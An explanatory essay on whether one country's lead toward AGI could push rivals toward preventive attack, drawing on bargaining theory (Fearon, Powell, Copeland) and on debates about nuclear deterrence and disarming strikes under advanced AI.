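# Whether a leading nation's progress toward AGI would push rival states toward conflict or preemptive action

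## What could a state do about a rival that is ahead in AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Several American companies say they are trying to build it, and some Chinese companies want to as well. Many AI experts expect the first country with AGI to gain large military and economic advantages. If they are right, or if governments merely believe they are, a country that saw a rival about to build AGI first might try to stop it by force.

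Suppose an intelligence service tells its government that a rival country will probably have AGI within a year, while the government's own companies need at least two. The estimate could be badly wrong in either direction, and nobody can confidently predict what the rival would do with AGI. The government can wait and hope to catch up, or act now, while the two countries are still roughly equal. Leaders usually can't choose when they face such a decision. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that American policymakers could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst of what followed. Chorev and Predd think AGI could disrupt governments even more than these events did.

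### What the rival would have

Writers on the subject disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses roughly the definition above. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), adds that AGI must be able to improve itself without human help. A few people maintain that AGI has already arrived. Two governments with the same intelligence about a rival could therefore disagree about whether it is a year from AGI, five years away or already there.

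Much of the fear of coming second is about superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI could lead to superintelligence by doing the work of AI researchers and helping build a better system, which would then be better still at AI research. Writers call a fast version of this cycle an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents is arguably an early stage of it. If the cycle runs fast, a country that reaches AGI a year early might have superintelligence before its rival has AGI. If shortages of chips, power or factories slow it down, the rival has time to catch up.

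The rival's greatest fear is that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals and to keep that position. A country that could defeat anyone this year but will lose its lead by next year does not have one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, because its holder would first have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. They also argue that fear of such an advantage could be dangerous even if no state can gain one.

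That fear feeds a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. An AI system that a government builds to find weaknesses in its own computer networks can also find weaknesses in everyone else's. Other states can't easily check how strong the system is. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so governments are likely to disagree about who is stronger.

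### Preventive and preemptive action

A state acts preemptively when it believes a rival's attack is imminent. The textbook example is June 1967, when Israel struck Egypt while Egyptian forces were massing in the Sinai. A state acts preventively when no attack is imminent but it wants to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. The standard example is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack Israel, but Israel's leaders feared what it might do once it had one.

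International law generally allows force only in self-defence or with the approval of the UN Security Council. Lawyers have traditionally extended self-defence to cover striking first when an attack is nearly certain and imminent, since a state that waited would be hit. A preventive attack fails this test because the danger may never arrive and there is still time to try means other than force.

On these definitions, bombing a data centre to keep a rival from finishing AGI is preventive. It would be preemptive only if the attacker believed that the rival was about to use its AI in an attack, for example to disable the other side's nuclear forces within days. That could happen, and Rendall and colleagues worry that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. But writers on AI often say "preemptive" when they mean "preventive". Even Mueller, who defines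 preventive attack with some care, discusses preventive strikes under the heading "protect and preempt". The difference matters because "preemptive" suggests that the attacker faces an imminent threat and so has a legal excuse, which would not be true of a state attacking an unfinished AI programme.

### The range of responses

A worried government could respond in at least eight ways. The first three involve no attack, and states already use versions of them.

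The mildest response is to race, spending more on chips, electricity and researchers to try to catch up. Countries that are ahead race too. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI its top recommendation, as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* recounts.

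Export controls are an escalation because they aim to slow the rival down. US-led restrictions have cut China off from the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A country that is behind can do the same if it controls a material or component the leader can't easily get elsewhere.

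A state could also use espionage. The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A spy who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, although running it still takes chips. A related practice is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, The Korea Times reported. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists distillation and stolen secrets or weights among the ways a Chinese company can stay close behind an American one.

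The other five responses do damage, or threaten to:

- **Covert sabotage.** An insider might plant faults in a company's code, or agents might start a fire at a power substation and make it look like an accident. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, starts here.
- **Cyberattack.** This overlaps with sabotage, since saboteurs can work through computer networks. As a separate step it means something larger and harder to hide, such as shutting down a group of data centres or the grid that feeds them.
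- **Blockade.** Ships and aircraft stop the rival from importing what it needs. Taiwan is the obvious place, because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from there.
- **Air or missile strikes.** The targets would be data centres, chip factories or power stations.
- **General war.** Destroying the rival's AI programme becomes one aim among many.

People could be targets as well as buildings. Mueller includes AI researchers and even investors among those whom an attacker might threaten or kill.

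This order of severity is only rough. A cyberattack that blacks out a region in winter could kill more people than a missile that hits an unfinished data centre. Mueller considers both how destructive and outrageous an attack is and how clearly the victim can tell who did it. Covert sabotage could tempt a government that would never consider an air strike, partly because a victim who can't identify the attacker has trouble retaliating. The threat of retaliation therefore deters less.

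"Conflict" can mean any of these last five responses, so a claim about how likely it is is unclear unless its author specifies which. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. Mueller counts cyberattacks as preventive attacks and acknowledges that this is looser than the usual definition of preventive war. Patell and Guest place work by Burdette and several colleagues at the low end of the literature on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, at the high end. Much of that gap is probably real disagreement, but some of it may arise because MAIM begins with covert sabotage, and a person can consistently expect sabotage without expecting a war.

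A state might also attack a rival's AI programme for reasons other than fear of the rival's lead in AI. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might strike the other's data centres simply to weaken it.

### Who leads in December 2026

The United States leads China in AI. As measured by the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from an American developer. The best Chinese models, from companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap may reach nine months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, describes a closer race, with a performance difference of around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

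### When a lead would cause an attack

Mueller argues that the AI race would cause fighting that would not otherwise happen only if leaders acquired a motive for using force and then decided that using it was a good idea. They would have a motive only if the stakes were large and they believed so, and they would choose force only if an attack was feasible and they had no better option.

The case for attacking a country that is ahead in AI depends on its lead being large and lasting. If AGI spreads to every major economy within a couple of years and leaves the first country only modestly richer, a government that understood this would have little reason to risk a war over it.

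Leaders also have to believe in those stakes, and Patell and Guest divide this belief into three parts. A rival of the United States would have to think that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would want to use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Doubt about any of these weakens the reason to attack. So does doubt that the advantage would last, since a country that expects to catch up only has to survive until then.

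A government could underestimate or overestimate the stakes. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, in which case even enormous stakes would not lead to an attack. A government that overestimates the stakes could attack to prevent an advantage that was never achievable. People can also misjudge the size of the lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still describe China as catching up or potentially winning. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

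A government that believes the danger is real still needs an attack that would work. It has to find the right targets, set the rival back by a useful amount of time, and be able to bear the rival's response. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The difficulty also depends heavily on the kind of attack, because causing a fault in one data centre is far easier than destroying a national AI programme.

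The last condition is that no better option is available. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect China to make better use of it. China would then prioritize espionage, and an attack might damage the research it hoped to copy. The leading country could also offer a deal, promising to share the gains or leave its rivals alone. Such a promise runs into the commitment problem, which is that a state cannot convince others it will keep a promise once it is strong enough to break it.

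## Why can an expected shift in power cause a war that neither side wants?

War destroys things that both sides value. If two governments knew how a war between them would end, they could agree to that result without fighting and keep the people, money and cities they would have lost. No government knows this in advance, but *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows that a deal both sides prefer to fighting should still nearly always exist.

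Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player ($50 minus $20), and both do better with any split that leaves each of them more than $30. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. If one player is stronger, with an 80 percent chance of winning, the range moves to between $60 and $100 for that player, but its width is still $40, the total cost of the war.

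Even if a state went to war because it expected to gain, we still have to explain why the two sides missed a deal that would have given both of them more. Fearon finds two convincing reasons. The first is that governments have private information about their own strength and an incentive to bluff about it. If both players are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 will satisfy them. They can't always resolve this by talking, because a state that explains how it would win may ruin its plan. A government with a secret AI system would have the same problem.

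Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when the two governments agree exactly about who is stronger. It may also explain wars over prizes that can't be divided. Only one country can hold a decisive strategic advantage, for example, so there seems to be nothing to bargain over. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that both sides would still do better to draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war but none of the damage. They don't draw lots, because the loser could refuse to accept the result.

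### How a shift in power breaks the deal

Suppose a state is weak now but will soon be strong. Its rival could attack while the rival still has a good chance of winning, so the rising state has to offer enough to make peace more attractive. It can hand over a lot today, but the rival won't believe any promise about later years that the rising state would want to break once it is strong. If what the rival believes it will get is worth less to it than fighting now, it attacks.

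Powell shows that an expected shift in power causes a war neither side wants when the shift in a single period is larger than what the two sides together would lose by fighting. Both would prefer a lasting peaceful division, but nobody can enforce one.

Fearon stresses that the declining state in this argument fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. The rival doesn't have to be unusually greedy or hostile, since any state in its position would be tempted to ask for more.

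### A worked example

Fearon gives war a fixed cost, which makes the result easy to calculate. Two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. The rising state proposes a split each year, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. Four letters are enough to describe the declining state's choice:

- d is the discount factor, or how much a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff today.
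- p is the declining state's chance of winning a war now.
- s is how far that chance will fall by next year.
- c is the declining state's cost of war, in the same units as the prize.

Holding the whole prize forever is worth 1 + d + d² + ... = 1/(1 − d). If the declining state fights now, it wins the prize with probability p and loses c whether or not it wins, so fighting is worth p/(1 − d) − c.

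If it waits, the most it can receive this year is the entire prize, worth 1. Next year its chance of winning is only p − s, and the rising state will offer just enough to stop it from fighting, which is (p − s)/(1 − d) − c. If this number is negative, war has become so unattractive that the declining state will accept nothing at all, and it gets 0. Either way, next year's amount counts for d times as much today. The declining state therefore fights now if

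p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × the larger of 0 and (p − s)/(1 − d) − c.

If d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the whole prize is worth 10 and the two states are evenly matched. If c = 2, fighting now is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (3 − 10s), or 3.7 − 9s, so fighting is better once s is above 0.078. In this example, a drop in the declining state's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 42 percent makes war unavoidable, even if the rising state gives up everything it can offer this year.

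If c = 4, fighting now is worth only 1 to the declining state. The rising state can match that by handing over this year's prize, so the declining state has no reason to fight, however weak it will be next year.

| Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Smallest fall in the chance of winning that causes war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 7 points |
| 2 | 3 | about 8 points |
| 3 | 2 | about 9 points |
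| 4 or more | 1 or less | no fall is large enough |

The cost of war makes little difference until it reaches 4, and then it prevents war completely. Powell's version, in which war destroys a share of the prize, has a similar cutoff. If the two states are evenly matched and very patient, no shift in power can cause a war that would destroy a third of the prize.

The exact numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. With d = 0.95, the future matters more, and the cost of war has to reach 9 to rule war out. The 8-point figure also assumes that the rising state keeps everything the two sides save by staying at peace. If the declining state could keep those savings, and war cost the rising state 2 as well, the fall would have to be about 48 points. How the two sides expect to share the gains from peace can therefore matter more than the size of the shift.

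The speed of the shift also matters. With c = 2, losing 20 points in one year causes a war, but losing 5 points a year for four years does not, because the rising state can compensate its rival for each small loss as it comes. A fast intelligence explosion therefore worries people who would be relaxed about a slow one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that states might take destabilising steps to stop a rival from starting an intelligence explosion, or take risks in rushing to start their own.

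If the speed of the shift is the danger, slowing it can prevent a war. Fearon notes that a rising state may even want to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so could prevent an attack. The declining state can also slow the shift by force. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, describe a model by Schram in which a declining power starts a low-level conflict to delay its rival's rise, which removes the need for a full war. Sabotaging an AI programme might work the same way, if the victim didn't escalate.

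### When a state fears for its survival

In the example so far, the worst outcome of peace is a share of zero. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may fear something much worse, such as conquest or the overthrow of its political system. The declining state suffers this one-off loss, L, if it fights now and loses, or if it waits and ends up at the leader's mercy.

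Now suppose that the cost of war is c = 10, as much as the whole prize is worth, and that the declining state is certain to lose any war after this year. Fighting now gives it an even chance of winning and an even chance of suffering L, so fighting is worth 5 − 10 − 0.5L. Waiting brings this year's prize and then L for certain, which is worth 1 − 0.9L. Fighting is better when 0.4L is greater than 6, which means L is greater than 15.

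A war this expensive would never make sense without L, but once L is included, the declining state will fight if it thinks falling under the leader's power would be more than one and a half times as bad as losing the whole prize forever. High war costs are a strong deterrent between states competing for wealth or influence, but a much weaker one when one of the states fears for its survival.

This result depends on how certain the declining state is of the danger. Suppose it thinks the chance that the leader would use its power to destroy it is only 70 percent. War then makes sense only if L is above 46, and if the chance is 55 percent or lower, no L is large enough. A declining state that is already weak also has less reason to fight. If its chance of winning now is 20 percent instead of 50, and it is again certain of the danger, L has to exceed 90. The cost of war, c, may also grow with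 the stakes, especially if the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the original example, war makes sense only if c is less than 4 plus two-fifths of L.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis makes a similar point without the algebra. He thinks that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, and that the worst form of exploitation is the loss of sovereignty. A state that can survive being cheated or surprised can wait until its rival's intentions are clear, but a government that thinks AGI could leave it defenceless within months may feel unable to wait.

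### Does AI make attack easier than defence?

According to Jervis, a security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for attack and defence look alike.

The advantage of striking first can be large enough to rule out a deal by itself. In Fearon's $100 example, suppose that whoever strikes first has a 75 percent chance of winning. Each player can then expect $55 from a surprise attack, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that does not strike gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large and thinks they are more likely to make other causes of war worse by leaving less room for a deal.

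Most of the evidence about AI concerns cyberattacks, and it is mixed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says attackers have the advantage, since they need to find only one weakness and AI could exploit it before any human defender could respond. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) says a lot depends on whether defenders spend money on defence. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a speculative forum post, reports an argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that small numbers of cyberattacks or drones favour the attacker, while a larger build-up on both sides eventually favours the defender, who can find and close the gaps. The balance may also differ between fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

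Much of this work is about criminals and companies, and a contest between two governments could turn out differently. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that AI helps defenders, whether organisations or nations, only if they can obtain and run the most capable systems. If so, the country with the best AI would be better at both attack and defence, and a country that was behind would have trouble protecting itself even if AI favoured defenders in general.

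Jervis also asks whether a state does better to strike now or to wait, regardless of what its weapons cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage, and that this might lead to strikes on AI infrastructure. This forecast assumes that the lead would be worth a great deal. But AI could create pressure to act early just by making a state's position much worse next year than it is this year, even if it didn't favour attackers in every battle.

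### Can a rival tell what an AI system is for?

Jervis's other condition, whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence, is easier to judge. A fort protects territory but can't invade anyone, so a state that builds only forts doesn't frighten its neighbours. When the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognise each other, get some warning of aggression, and agree to ban the weapons that only an attacker needs.

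AI mostly fails this test. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which an AI system probes a network for ways to break in. Both the network's owner and an attacker can use the results. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that some tools may suit one side more, since one model might be especially good at finding vulnerabilities while another is better at writing patches or detecting intruders. That difference may help rivals judge narrow systems, but AGI by definition can do both jobs. Even if a government built AGI only to cure diseases and guard its own networks, the system could still attack other networks, and a rival could not tell from looking at the data centres which use the government intended.

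Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds. If AI makes attack easier and nobody can distinguish the two kinds of preparation, the result is the worst of the four, which Jervis calls "doubly dangerous" and compares to Europe before the First World War. If defence is easier instead, the security dilemma remains but is milder, as in most of history. Nobody yet knows which of these AI will produce, and governments may act on a wrong guess. European leaders in 1914 thought that attackers had a large advantage, and they learned from trench warfare that they were wrong only after the war had begun.

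### Which declining powers are dangerous?

Fearon and Powell show why decline can lead to war between two hypothetical states. Copeland (2000) argues in *The Origins of Major War* that the real great powers likely to start a war are those that are militarily dominant but expect to decline. A rising state has no good reason to attack early, since it will have a better chance of winning if it waits.

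When there are several great powers, Copeland expects a declining state to start a major war only if it is much stronger than each of the others, because it may have to fight many of them. If there are only two, the declining state might attack when it is roughly equal to its rival, or sometimes even when it is weaker. A rivalry between the United States and China is closer to the two-power case, so his theory doesn't rule out an attack by either.

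Copeland also thinks that war becomes more likely when leaders see their decline as both deep and inevitable. A country could fall far behind in AI but expect to recover, or it could expect to remain slightly behind forever. If it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it fears a decline that is both large and permanent. Copeland distinguishes military, economic and potential power, and a lead in AI might show up in the economy years before it changed the military balance. The state falling behind would then still have strong forces but little hope of keeping up, which is when going to war soon looks most attractive.

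Unlike Fearon, Copeland assumes that states are unsure what their rivals will want in the future. AI could increase that uncertainty. Patell and Guest observe that a government's aims can change when its leaders change. A rival that trusted today's American president would still have to worry about the next one. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect a government to become more aggressive as it nears dominance.

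### Objections

The model assumes that both governments know how power will shift. In the worked example, war depends on whether the declining state's chance of winning will fall by 7 points or by 9, and no intelligence agency can estimate the drop that precisely. AI is especially hard to measure, so leaders could easily misjudge the shift in either direction. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular crisis ends in war. If Gartzke is right, the theory can identify dangerous situations but can't predict which will lead to fighting.

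A declining state can also try to stop its decline by building up its own forces, looking for allies or catching up in the technology that put it behind. In the worked example with c = 2, a fall of 20 points causes war if it is permanent or lasts three years. But if the declining state expects to be back at even odds after one or two years, it does better to wait. So a country that expects to catch up has less reason to attack, provided that the leader does nothing irreversible in the meantime. A short lead can still be dangerous if it is large enough to tempt the leader to use it before it disappears.

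The expense of keeping up with a rival can create a different motive for war. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. President Eisenhower worried about this in a 1953 letter on the expense of staying ahead of the Soviet Union. An AI race that took a growing share of both countries' budgets every year could present them with the same choice.

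The last objection is that states usually tolerate decline. The historical evidence is hard to interpret, partly because people who study wars will find more preventive motives than people who study declines. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* counts twelve wars among sixteen rivalries between a rising and a ruling power, but those wars weren't necessarily preventive. Fearon cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own, and thinks that Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 mainly made it more willing to take risks in a crisis that had already begun. Fear of a rival's AGI might likewise have little effect in the absence of a crisis, but make both governments less willing to back down if they were already in a confrontation over Taiwan.

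## Could AGI give one country a decisive and lasting advantage?

A country that is behind in AI has the strongest reason to attack if it thinks the leader is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If both countries have nuclear weapons, then to gain that advantage the leader would have to be able to escape retaliation by its rival, which no country has managed against a major nuclear power since the late 1950s. It would also have to do this before the rival caught up in AI.

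Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five problems that AGI could create for national security. AGI could give its first owner decisive "wonder weapons", shift the global balance of power, help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction, produce artificial agents that are themselves a threat, and make relations between states less stable. James Fearon, who wrote *Rationalist Explanations for War*, assesses this list in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or preemptive attacks, and he worries more about terrorists with biological weapons.

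### The case for a decisive advantage

The case for a decisive advantage starts with an intelligence explosion, after which the first country to have superintelligence could develop weapons much faster than anyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Rendall and colleagues cite it among several works arguing that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think the world is likely to see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if AI keeps scaling up and nobody agrees to slow down. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

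*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military superiority that AGI might give a country. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. It might have a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or much better drones. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also take away its rivals' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Its AI might find every nuclear submarine and every truck that carries nuclear missiles, and its missile defences might shoot down any missiles that the first strike missed.

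A country that could find and destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons would have to shoot down only the rest. China has about 600 warheads, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). If an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of them, 60 would be left, and defences that stopped 90 percent of those would let six through. Neither the strike nor the defences would have to be perfect to stop nearly all the warheads, but six nuclear explosions in American cities would still be the worst disaster in the country's history.

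In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive, but that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Satellites with lasers might spot submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. The radar satellites could also track mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down surviving missiles. Pimpale adds that more accurate warheads could be much less powerful, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order one.

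At today's prices, stopping a missile costs more than building one. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country can build missiles faster than its rival can afford to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the country with better AI could stop every missile its rival built and spend only a tenth as much as the rival.

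This example assumes a larger cost cut than Pimpale forecasts. Pimpale thinks AI could cut military costs by a factor of ten, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and only make the two sides' costs even. Cheap decoys would then favour the country firing the missiles. Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. Two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spend 31 to 51 percent of their budgets on building and launching rockets and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The remaining savings would have to come from production, where Pimpale thinks AI would also help because many components are cheap to make but expensive to design and test.

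### Why Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon objects to arguments that assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, one can imagine a weapon to defeat every defence, and the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere. He therefore asks what even a superintelligence could not do. If a general chooses between several routes by tossing a coin in private, an AI can't know the result before the order goes out. It can't reliably forecast a war whose course depends on countless unrecorded details. And even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until thousands of people have built the factories, written the procedures and changed how they work.

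To escape retaliation, a country would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely because a rival could respond in so many ways, even without AGI of its own.

A rival's simplest response is to hide its weapons, add decoys and move the real ones at random. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, describe some of the methods for hiding them in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. An army can string netting over its roads, drive its launchers at night or under cloud, and build fake ones. If a country has 100 real launchers and 400 convincing fakes, an attacker that can hit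 only 400 of the 500 targets would leave about 20 real launchers intact. One surviving submarine may be enough, since it can carry as many as 200 warheads.

The attacker also can't rehearse. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy that might mistake a realistic test for the real thing. Fearon doesn't see how even AGI could estimate the odds of success for a plan with so many thousands of uncertain steps. Some simple arithmetic shows how reliable each step would have to be. If every strike succeeds or fails independently of the others, the attacker's chance of destroying all of its targets is:

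| Real targets | Each strike works 95% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | almost zero | 5% | 74% |

The strikes would not be independent, because a hidden flaw in the attacker's software could make hundreds of them fail together. Without a realistic test, the attacker might never discover the flaw.

An attacker could target the nuclear command system instead of the weapons. Fearon proposes air-gapping command networks, which means physically disconnecting them from all other networks, and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Most nuclear systems are already air-gapped to some degree. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and also the hardest to assess. But an attack that cuts communications may only delay retaliation.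 British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct them to retaliate if Britain no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

Fearon admits he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run these systems. He isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems in that case.

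Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly, Fearon thinks, because it worries about American missile defence. Traffickers get large amounts of drugs across borders, so a government that feared losing its deterrent could try to smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, countries could keep their missile submarines in places like Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where no enemy navy can follow. A perfect shield is also a long way off. Winter-Levy mentions American plans that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

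North Korea is Fearon's main evidence that wealth doesn't allow a country to conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States, and Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economies at a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet neither the United States nor South Korea can safely invade it, and American pressure has not made it give up its weapons. Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which size and strength decide, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. An economic boom from AGI would therefore not let a country dictate to a nuclear rival on anything the rival considers vital.

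This is strong evidence about economic power but weaker evidence about AGI. North Korea is safe because it can retaliate, and people who fear AGI think AGI might remove that ability. The Chinese and American governments also might not be reassured that a country can fall a thousandfold behind and still be as safe as North Korea.

### Could any computer find every weapon?

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon. To find all of a rival's weapons, a computer has to combine sonar, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals into a single picture, a task called sensor fusion. Each faint signal might come from a submarine, a decoy or a whale, so a thousand of them have far too many possible explanations to check. According to Fearon, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science show that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike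 is impossible, however good the computer. Geist thinks this may be true even of quantum computers.

Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim. Such results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and an approximate answer to an easier case might be good enough to act on. But the defender can make the case harder with each decoy it adds.

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Geist's view that AI could improve military deception, acting as a "fog of war machine" that keeps deterrence working. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine as a possible superweapon because an attacker could use it to hide its intentions. Deception probably helps the defender more, because a disarming strike requires near certainty about where every weapon is, and the defender only has to create doubt.

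Leaders differ in how much doubt about a first strike's success would deter them. Most academic theorists think a country is still deterred if a tenth of its rival's weapons would survive. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who takes that view seriously might be tempted to strike first even if an AI system would miss many of the rival's weapons.

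### What Fearon concedes

Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken today's deterrents. He expects threatened countries to restore them, but the resulting arms race would be expensive and dangerous. Mobile launchers that drive faster, for example, have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may also give lower-ranking officers the authority to fire, a risk Winter-Levy also identifies. Pimpale thinks that even before a rival had finished building its satellites and interceptors, countries would start to rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack.

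Fearon doubts that a leader would calmly plan a disarming strike. He is more worried about a severe crisis, or the first days of a war, in which each government fears that the other is about to attempt one. Each then has a reason to fire first, even if neither could disarm the other. This would be preemptive action in the strict sense, and leaders might have very little time to reconsider it. Governments have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and decide what to do, and AI Frontiers reports that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten.

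Fearon also concedes that AGI could matter a great deal in a non-nuclear war. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If one country could find every intruder in its own networks while shutting down its enemy's communications, its conventional forces would have a large advantage, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. He guesses that once several countries have AGI, it will favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire.

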